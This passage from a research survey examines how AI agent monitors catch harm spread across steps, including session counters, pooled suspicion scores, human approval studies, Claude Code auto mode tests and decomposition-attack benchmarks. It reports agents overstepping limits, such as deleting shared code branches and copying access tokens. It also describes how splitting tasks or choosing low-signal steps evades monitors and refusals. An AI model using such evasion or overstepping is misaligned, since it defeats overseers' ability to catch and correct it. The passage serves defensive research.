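Their own model keeps a table of who has opened what. They insist that each row stand for a person, not for a person using a particular program. Otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. It is easy to make the same mistake with agents by starting each session with an empty record.

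A table of reads cannot stop information from passing through a colleague. Suppose one analyst copies facts about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, and a colleague who works on Oil Company B then reads them there. Neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore also forbid an analyst from writing to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this rule lets a person write to only one object, and proposed adding walls as information spreads. The wall also requires more staff, since a firm that advises five competing carmakers needs at least five analysts. If the analysts were agents, the firm would need five separate histories, and separating them would do little good if the agents shared what they had read.

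Kaptein and colleagues generalise such rules to agents. In their framework, a policy is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

which gives the probability that a proposed step s* breaks the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, and Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores P and Σ. A policy that separates a bank's advisers from its traders needs Σ, because an adviser's agent could read deal data and then delegate work to a trader's agent, and neither agent's path alone would show the breach.

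Kaptein and colleagues propose a short running summary so that the monitor doesn't have to reread the whole path before each step. The summary would include entries such as the number of steps and whether a person has given approval. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments. The framework assumes that agents don't model the monitor and plan around it. They consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile, and a scheming model would violate it.

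The summary needs to include a running total to catch harm that builds up gradually. One of the paper's example policies instead scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. That score doesn't grow with repetition, so forty reads of mildly sensitive records count the same as one.

### Forty small payments

Suppose a firm lets its agent pay invoices of up to $250 without approval. Forty payments of $240 would all be allowed, though they total $9,600.

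A session monitor can add up the payments and stop the agent at $1,000. This works if all forty payments fall in one session: the agent makes four, for a total of $960, and the monitor blocks the fifth. But if the payments fall four to a session over ten sessions, and nothing links the sessions, each total stays at $960 and all forty go through. With a limit of L per session and m unlinked sessions, the most that can leave the firm is

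L × m = $1,000 × 10 = $10,000.

The firm could lower the session limit, but to keep the total within $1,000 over ten sessions, it would have to allow no more than $100 in each, and the agent could not then pay a $240 invoice. If the number of sessions is unlimited, no session limit above zero caps the total.

A counter can instead be attached to something that lasts longer than a session. Ray's example is a cap on what an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and allows a payment only if the total stays within the cap. Such a counter takes little memory, and it would stop the forty payments if they all went to one recipient on one day. But the firm could still lose up to the cap multiplied by the number of recipients and days, just as a per-session cap is multiplied by the number of sessions, so only a counter on the firm's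 whole account limits its total loss.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that budgets and authority should narrow whenever one agent hands work to another. To keep the total bounded, the helpers' budgets must also come out of a single balance. If the only rule were that no helper may have a larger budget than the agent that delegated to it, ten helpers could each use the full amount.

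Counters work well when harm depends on quantity and somebody can say how much is too much. But a firm with forty genuine invoices also pays out $9,600, and a $1,000 cap on the whole account would stop its ordinary business. Without that cap, the monitor has to classify these particular payments as suspicious or not, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor gives each step a suspicion score. Scores for harmless steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful steps follow one with mean 0.3 and the same standard deviation. A single score is weak evidence, because a random harmful step scores higher than a random harmless one only about 58% of the time. Assume for now that the scores are independent and that a campaign consists of forty harmful steps, four in each of ten sessions.

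A fair comparison between ways of judging steps gives each the same overall false-positive rate. Here, that rate is the share of forty-step harmless sets that trigger at least one alarm. If a monitor judges each step on its own and flags 0.1% of harmless steps, its rate per set is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%. The comparison sets the other ways of judging to 3.9% as well.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For single steps, the threshold is 3.09, because 1 − Φ(3.09) = 0.001. A harmful step exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.3), which is 0.0026. The chance that at least one of the forty does so is

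1 − (1 − 0.0026)⁴⁰ ≈ 10%.

To judge sessions separately, the monitor adds the four scores in each. The mean of a harmful session's sum is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and its standard deviation is √4 = 2, so after division by 2 the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1. Ten sessions share the 3.9%, which leaves about 0.4% for each and puts the threshold at 2.65. A harmful session exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ(2.65 − 0.6) ≈ 0.020, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is

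1 − (1 − 0.020)¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If the monitor pools all forty steps, the sum has mean 12 and standard deviation √40 ≈ 6.32. After scaling, the mean is 12/6.32 ≈ 1.897. There is only one test, so it can use the whole 3.9%, and the threshold falls to 1.76. Recall is then

1 − Φ(1.76 − 1.897) ≈ 55%.

| How the monitor judges the forty steps | Number of tests | Threshold | Recall if the harmful mean is 0.3 | Recall if it is 0.15 |
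|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | 40 | 3.09 | 10% | 6% |
| In ten separate sessions | 10 | 2.65 | 18% | 9% |
| All together | 1 | 1.76 | 55% | 21% |

*Share of harmful campaigns caught, with alarms on 3.9% of harmless sets of forty steps. Scores are independent.*

Pooling helps because the harmful part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. No other way of combining the scores would do better here. Ray cites Neyman and Pearson's classical result that, for a given false-positive rate, the best test compares how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. In this example, the logarithm of that ratio is 0.3 times the sum of the scores, minus 1.8, so the sum is all the monitor needs from the scores. To reach a detection rate above 55% at the same false-positive rate, it would need better evidence.

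The gain depends heavily on the assumed mean. Halving it to 0.15 cuts pooled recall to about 21%, and getting back to 55% would take 160 steps instead of 40. With a mean of 0, all three methods catch 3.9% of harmful sets, the same share they flag among harmless ones. A scheming model with some knowledge of the monitor would presumably choose steps with a lower mean.

Independence is also a generous assumption. A customer in an unusual business may make every step look slightly odd. If any two of the forty scores have a correlation of ρ, the scaled mean of the pooled sum becomes

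0.3 × √(40 / (1 + 39ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.86 instead of 1.90, and pooled recall falls from 55% to about 18%. More steps would hardly help, because recall would level off at about 21%. An operator who wrongly assumed independence would also set the wrong threshold and flag about one harmless set in five instead of one in 26.

How much pooling helps depends on where the correlation comes from. If the scores in a session are correlated at 0.5 because they concern the same odd task, but different sessions are independent, pooling the scores from all sessions catches about 29%, while judging each session separately catches about 11%. Pooling across sessions averages out the peculiarities of single sessions, but not something that all the sessions share, such as the customer's line of business.

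Even 55% recall is less useful than it looks. Among 10,000 harmless customers and 20 harmful ones, the pooled monitor would catch 11 harmful campaigns but raise about 390 false alarms. If the firm could tolerate only ten false alarms, a rate of 0.1%, recall would fall to about 12%. The result also comes only after the fortieth step, when the harm may be complete. A single test after twenty steps would catch about 34% of campaigns.

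The calculation treats the steps as fixed, but an agent may change course after a block. Ray proves that scores and runs without blocking cannot in general show how well a gate will work once it starts blocking actions. For example, two agents may behave identically until the first block, after which one gives up and the other tries another violation. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much real monitors gain from pooling.

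### What no record contains

Even if a monitor perfectly remembers every session, someone must still specify the harm. The rule "no outside email after reading the deal file" is easy to enforce because someone has already turned a worry into a condition on tool calls. Schneider warns that writing such a condition takes detailed knowledge of the system. His own rule against sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. Other conditions depend on what a text means. Ray gives the example of a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, where only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data.

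Pandey and colleagues ran into the problem themselves when they tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the secret reason for a meeting affect the slots it offered. Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak, but they then saw in the raw outputs that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a difference in wording as a leak. When they defined disclosure as the policy intended, they found no leak in 80 episodes.

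A suspicion score doesn't need an exact rule, but it still depends on someone's idea of what harm looks like. In the calculation above, the mean rises from 0 to 0.3 because of that idea. If a scheming model pursued a harm that nobody had thought of, the mean could stay close to 0.

The record may also be incomplete. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes monitors that run inside an operating system and proves that they detect every violation of their policies, provided that every relevant event reaches them. This condition is hard to meet with agents, because a single permitted call can run a script that does many things. Kaptein and colleagues list such scripts among their open problems. *Tether* (2026) partly addresses this by first running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and applying its policies to the resulting operations,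 so a network connection opened inside a script is checked too.

The record's entries must also be true. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that history-based policies can depend on trace content that an attacker can write. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's memory. If an agent has broad access to the machine it runs on, an operator has to set up this protection deliberately.

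Other effects never enter the record. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people may rely on an AI system, allows for changes in the world that add nothing to the recorded trace. Two emails that each reveal nothing might together give away the purchase price to a partner who already knows half the terms. Brewer and Nash accepted the same limit in 1989. Their system records only what an analyst has opened on the computer, so someone who heard about Oil Company B over lunch still starts with an empty row in the table.

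## Tests of checks that judge one action at a time

A memoryless check cannot stop a harmful sequence if every action in the sequence is acceptable on its own. But few real safeguards are strictly memoryless, and a harmful plan may include an action that looks wrong by itself, so we need experiments to measure how much these checks catch. Researchers have tested fixed rules, people who approve or refuse actions, and classifiers that stand in for those people. Most of these tests score single actions, so a check can do well in them and still miss harm spread over several steps.

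### Fixed rules and a compromised model

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar tested rules against a model that does everything an attacker wants. They built a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools only read or list things, such as files, emails and web pages. The other seven have effects, such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing a setting on industrial equipment. A call with effects is a violation if it differs from what the user's request authorises. Each violation has a severity, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data, and the harm in an episode is the severity of its worst violation.

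The study compared four monitors, each stricter than the last. The loosest checks only whether the tool is on a list. The next two also check the details of the call, such as an email's recipient or a file's location, one crudely and the other more carefully. The strictest allows only the calls that the user's task requires and restricts where confidential data may go.

The compromised model is a script rather than a language model. It follows every planted instruction and runs every variant of every attack in a prepared library.

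| Check | Episodes with a violation | Episodes with a severe violation | Mean harm, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Crude checks on details | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Careful checks on details | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Only the calls the task requires, plus a confidentiality rule | 23.1% | 0% | 0.69 |

*Simulated results against a fully compromised model. A violation is severe if it scores 8 or more.*

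The strictest monitor stopped every severe action, but 23.1% of episodes still contained a violation. Because the script tries everything, these percentages are counts of tasks. The 23.1% is three tasks out of 13, and three violations of severity 3 give a mean severity of 9/13, or 0.69. The remaining violations are false or misleading content inside permitted actions. In one task, the agent has to write a report on the pressure in a piece of equipment, and it writes a false one. Stricter checks on the tool call would not help, because the tool and the file are both correct.

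The low harm score depends on rating the tool and not the content. If false content counted as 9, like a change to the equipment's settings, the same three tasks would give a mean of 27/13, or about 2.1, and 23% of episodes would be severe. Aljumaily and colleagues also acknowledge that the strictest monitor's list of allowed calls is the same list that the scoring uses. A firm would rarely have that advantage. When they gave each rule a one-in-five chance of being missing, mean harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at two in five it rose to 3.21.

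The tests include the simplest kind of harm spread over steps, in which the agent reads a secret and then sends it to the attacker. The confidentiality rule is meant to stop this, so the strictest monitor presumably keeps some record of what the agent has read. Apart from false content, though, the scoring counts only unauthorised calls, so harm made up wholly of authorised calls, such as forty payments of $240, would score zero with or without a monitor.

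Aljumaily and colleagues then replaced the script with two small language models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These models had no hostile aim, but they often followed planted instructions. Each model ran 156 episodes behind the strictest monitor. The smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of its episodes, and the monitor let 2 of these calls through. The larger model proposed it in 84%, and the monitor let 12 through. All 14 calls were false pressure reports. Each task had 12 episodes, so the larger model falsified the report in every episode of that task.

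The smaller model also made unauthorised calls in 40% of the episodes that contained no attack. The strictest monitor blocked these too, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 50% to 71%. This is direct evidence that a rule on calls can block unauthorised calls whatever their cause.

The real runs supported the simulation's results for rules but not its assumptions about detectors. In the simulation, a persistent attacker always got past a defence that marks outside text and uses a model to look for planted instructions, but the same defence stopped all 156 attacks on the larger model in the real runs, though these attacks did not adapt to it.

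### People as the check

The simulation also included a human reviewer, who starts with a 90% chance of catching a violation and becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. With human approval and no rule-based monitor, every episode with the compromised model ended in a severe violation, the same result as with no check. Even when the reviewer did not tire, 92.6% of episodes ended in a severe violation, because the chance of at least one miss rises with each bad request. A reviewer who misses one bad request in ten has a 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, chance of missing at least one in 25.

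Software can reduce the damage by automatically refusing approval requests after a set number in one episode. A limit of one request cut severe episodes from 100% to 17.3% and mean harm from 10 to 2.25, while completion of honest tasks fell from 99.5% to 95.4%. The share of severe episodes was 37.4% with a limit of two and 97.8% with a limit of eight. But a limit only helps against a model that needs repeated approvals, and a scheming model may need just one, for an action that looks routine.

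Aljumaily and colleagues added human approval of the most dangerous calls after the strictest monitor, but this changed nothing because the monitor had already blocked those calls. Having humans also review milder calls in sessions where the agent had read outside data cut mean harm from 0.69 to 0.26. A scheming model that worked only with the firm's own files would not trigger this extra review. Mean harm returned to 0.69 in a comparable simulated case, where the marking of outside data failed completely. All the results on human approval come from simulation, with no real reviewers or models.

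People who review actions one at a time may also develop approval fatigue, in which they stop paying attention after many similar prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Approval fatigue would produce a high rate, but so could careful review, since most requests are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply that every request draws on, so a safeguard that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five.

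Many people also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

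Measuring attention directly requires planting requests that people ought to refuse, as Anthropic did in its study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

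The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each test involved a single command that was dangerous by itself, so the study did not cover harm spread over several steps.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The assistant took these steps on its own initiative, with no planted text to prompt them. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven excessive ones. For another group, a model handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the participants, including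 all seven excessive ones. This group blocked about 54% of the seven.

A third group set standing rules in advance for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mostly because people had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved the assistant's requests. In all three groups, each excessive action was visible in a single request, so this study did not test harm spread over several steps either.

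Hossain and colleagues tested whether people catch harm that is split across steps. Their 80 volunteers decided whether to approve an agent's requests, using one of four approval screens. Half of the requests were unsafe. In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the problem was visible only in the earlier steps, as when an agent attaches a file that it built from forbidden data.

| What the reviewer could see | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
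|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

*Approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, with 20 people and 240 decisions for each screen.*

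Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the record. Also stating the combined effect cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 or so percentage points, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved 22 of the 80 requests whose harm depended on earlier steps. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fullest screens.

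People caught far more in these two experiments than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed in many ways, but the share of bad requests seems important. Half of the requests in one experiment and seven of 18 in the other were bad, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session. Bad requests are presumably rare in ordinary work too, so the two experiments probably make human review look better than it is.

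Users seem to be more critical when they see several steps at once. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, and a scheming model could leave the harmful part out of its plan. Still, a plan gives the reviewer a chance to notice a harmful combination of steps.

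### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, the Claude Code classifier that replaces most permission prompts, is unusually well documented. In describing the design, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. The other two reasons are prompt injection and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, and scheming belongs to the last of these.

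Anthropic's defence against all four is to block the action. It tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both from internal testing. In past incidents, agents had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

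Blocking stops a scheming model only if one of its actions breaks a rule. An overeager agent has no reason to make its actions look harmless, so examples of overeagerness are likely to be fairly easy to spot. They are a poor guide to what a scheming model would do if it wanted to avoid notice.

According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier generally does not review read-only actions or edits to files in the agent's working folder. Anthropic reasons that routine coding should not have to wait for a check, and that developers can inspect and undo such edits later. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

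In the original design, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged a call, the model reviewed the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked, which raised the miss rate on a set of 52 overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

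The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's prose or the tools' output, since either could mislead it. When Anthropic tried adding both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

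The classifier takes earlier messages and calls into account. If a user writes "don't push", it should block any later attempt to push code. It allows an agent to delete jobs it started earlier in the session, but not jobs that belong to someone else. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier is instructed to judge what the script does, not just the command that starts it.

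This memory has gaps. Claude Code leaves read-only lookups, such as opening a file, out of the requests it sends to the classifier. If the office agent used this check, the classifier would receive the email to the partner but no record that the agent had read the deal file, so it would have to recognise the deal terms from the email's text. The current rules help by requiring the classifier to block sensitive details in a message unless the user authorised them for that recipient. A limit the user stated early can also disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

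The classifier uses the history largely to determine what the user has authorised, which can make it too lenient. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Several attempts to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

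Auto mode does review a whole sequence of actions in one situation, when an agent hands part of its task to a helper agent. The classifier checks the helper's full action history before the main agent receives the result. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning but still delivers the result. Anthropic gives no separate recall figure for this review.

### What the tests of auto mode measured

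Anthropic first evaluated auto mode on three sets of actions. The 0.4% rate of false blocks comes from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The 17% miss rate comes from the 52 overeager actions, which were also from real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% because of sampling error alone. On the third set, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7%.

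None of these figures measures harm spread over several steps. The set of 52 is unlikely to include any such harm, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. A series of harmless-looking steps that did damage without anyone noticing would not have entered the set.

Misses were far more common in an outside test that concentrated on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests, such as one to cancel a stale job that sat next to jobs the user had no authority over. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81%, including 51 that it exempted from review because they were edits to project files. Its classifier reviewed the other 91 and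 allowed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of 69 safe actions. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without auto mode and 32.8% with it.

Ji and colleagues caution that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose borderline cases. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April 2026. Ji and colleagues scored each action separately and used no hostile model, so the test did not cover decomposition. But a classifier that often misses a single action with the wrong target will probably miss harmful combinations of actions with acceptable targets even more often.

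Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses more deliberately. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Misses fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to make the improvements. On attacks Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the gain was not limited to the attacks Anthropic had used.

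The exercise came closer to testing harm split across steps, because the attacks were part of real sessions and the classifier could use the earlier calls. Neither company reports a separate miss rate for attacks that needed several steps. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) does discuss whether a check should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or later, when the agent runs or publishes it. This question arises only with multi-step attacks. Blocking early stops a lot of harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm.

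Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is below about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but the upper limit rises to about 4% if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, since the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same kind of attack.

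The classifier also had little to do with the zero. Without any safeguard, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the same Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's Codex gives a better idea of what a check can add. When its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. When Codex reviewed actions automatically, the rate fell to 5.83%, or 42 of 720 attacks.

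Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted Anthropic's argument that constant approval prompts do not work, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. Later that month, a security researcher reported an attack outside the 72 scenarios that succeeded in three or four of five runs. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each step of the attack was reasonable on its own. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the commissioned test did not settle how auto mode handles multi-step injection attacks. Even if auto mode stopped every injection attack, that would not show how it handles a scheming model, which needs no planted text.

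Anthropic also compared sessions from actual use that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Differences between the people and tasks in each mode may explain part of the gap. A model graded whole sessions, but it did so by the harmful actions they contained, and only after other systems had flagged them. Harm made up of individually harmless actions could therefore have gone unflagged or received a low grade.

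### The same monitor with and without memory

Little of this evidence isolates the effect of remembering earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues isolated it when they tested the monitor behind their approval screen. The monitor records where the contents of each file came from, compares the likely effect of the next action with the user's policy, and raises an alert if the two conflict. They tested it at 120 points where an agent was about to violate the policy. The next action was enough to show the violation at 40 of these points, but at the other 80 only the earlier steps revealed it.

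The full monitor caught 38 of the 40 and 69 of the 80. When Hossain and colleagues removed its record of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of the 80, so recall on harm that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 20%. At 120 matching harmless points, the full monitor raised five false alarms, only two more than the version without the record.

The 80 cases were five scripted versions of each of 16 scenarios, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The monitor also had a written policy for each task and a complete record of what every tool did. When the researchers withheld part of that record, recall on the same 80 cases fell to 64%. The attacks came from planted text, not from a model with its own plan, and each took place within a single session.

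## Tests of monitors that read a whole session

The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested caught far more when it had access to earlier steps, but it also had a written policy for every task. Most session monitors are simpler to set up because nobody has to describe the harm in advance. A language model reads the session so far and rates how suspicious it is. In tests, such monitors distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones well, but they are much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment.

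### What splitting does to refusals

Most models will refuse a plainly harmful task, but splitting the task into harmless-looking parts largely removes that protection. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) tested this with 50 agent tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 50% of the tasks when given them whole and 10% when given them in parts.

Newer models refuse more whole tasks, but their refusal rate drops even more when the tasks are split. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. The agents work with real software, including a database and a code-hosting service. Six of the seven models tested, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the same tasks were split, these models refused at least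 one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh, a smaller open-weight model, refused 23.8% of the tasks when they were whole and 1.8% when they were split.

The experimenters cleared the conversation after each part to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Each agent therefore had to judge every part without memory of the others, much as a per-step check does. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the parts one at a time to three safety classifiers, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. The tasks had six parts on average, so a classifier with an independent 3% chance of flagging each part would flag at least one part in only about 17% of tasks. DecompBench shows that a judge without memory catches little, but it doesn't test a session monitor.

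### A cheap monitor that rereads the requests

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether monitors that read a whole session can catch harm split into steps. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. Against GPT-4o, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average.

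The monitor tested by Chen and colleagues is a second, inexpensive model that rereads all of the user's requests each time a new one arrives. It estimates the probability that the user is working towards something harmful, and the session stops if the estimate passes a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, who reuse the dataset and the monitor's prompts, the study compared ten models in this role. A small model with worked examples, or with an instruction to reason first, beat larger reasoning models. Chen and colleagues, who call guarding against such attacks "surprisingly easy", report a defence success rate of 93%, higher than Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The monitor also cost 90% less and took half as long.

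The scoring helps explain this optimism. Each harmful task has a label on the request at which its goal becomes achievable, and a monitor succeeds only if its first flag comes at or before that request. This rightly penalises late flags, but it also gives full credit for flagging the first request, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A monitor could therefore score well by reacting to a suspicious topic. The two studies' findings also differ on how well such monitors work when somebody tries to disguise a split.

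### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues wanted to measure when a monitor flags a session as well as whether it does. Their benchmark has about 6,200 trajectories:

- 1,165 come from DecomposedHarm, of which 582 are harmful and 583 harmless.
- 582 are harder versions of the harmful ones.
- 2,828 contain a prompt injection and start from recorded AgentDojo runs. The agent obeys the planted text in 1,881 of them and ignores it in 947.
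- 1,644 are copies of harmful trajectories in which the agent refuses partway through.

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B wrote the agent's side of these conversations, apart from the recorded openings of the injection runs. It also generated the results of the tool calls, so no real tools ran.

The harm window starts at the first message in which the agent commits to something that is harmful in itself. It ends at the tool call that achieves the overall goal. If E is the number of the first of these messages, X the number of the last, and t* the number of the first message that the monitor flags, the monitor gets credit only if

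E ≤ t* ≤ X.

Recall then has three parts:

recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late.

In one 72-message trajectory, a user leads the agent step by step towards stealing a company's financial data.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email meant to trick staff into revealing their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Announces that it will send the email | In the window, which opens here |
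| 32 | Sends the email | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Announces that it will send the financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data | In the window, which closes here |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

*Timeline of a harmful trajectory from the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues.*

The draft falls outside the window because an unsent email harms nobody. The window opens with an announcement, before the tool call, so a flag then can still prevent the harm. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition and two for prompt injection, where the harm usually consists of one decision and one tool call.

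The start of the window is partly a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose the opening message for the decomposition trajectories. A model from OpenAI independently labelled 40 of the same trajectories and chose the same message in 27.

### Telling harmful sessions from harmless ones

Pramod and colleagues give each trajectory the highest score that any of its messages received. They use the AUC to measure how well a monitor separates harmful trajectories from harmless ones. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random harmful trajectory gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The weak scores in the earlier pooling example would have an AUC of 0.58.

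The study covers 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are prompts for general-purpose models, and three use ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows five of the prompts, with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest action, seen alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
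| The latest action, given the whole session | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes that a first model picks from the session | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |
| The overall intent of the tasks in the session | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| The requests and tool outputs only, with a prompt from Chen and colleagues | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 0.51 | – | – |

*Recall and timing with at most 10% of harmless trajectories flagged. A dash means that no threshold met this limit.*

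Monitors that judge the agent's actions in the context of the session do well on both decomposition and injection. Those that judge the content of the conversation do just as well on decomposition but no better than guessing on injection. Every injection trajectory contains a planted instruction, so the content looks equally alarming whether or not the agent follows it. When Pramod and colleagues let the last monitor in the table also read the agent's messages, and asked it about the agent's latest action, its AUC on injection rose from 0.51 to 0.85. The same change raised Qwen3.6 27B's AUC from 0.62 to 0.99.

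The ready-made classifiers had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on decomposition and 0.63 to 0.80 on injection. They sort text into categories of harmful content, none of which covers an assistant doing something its user never asked for.

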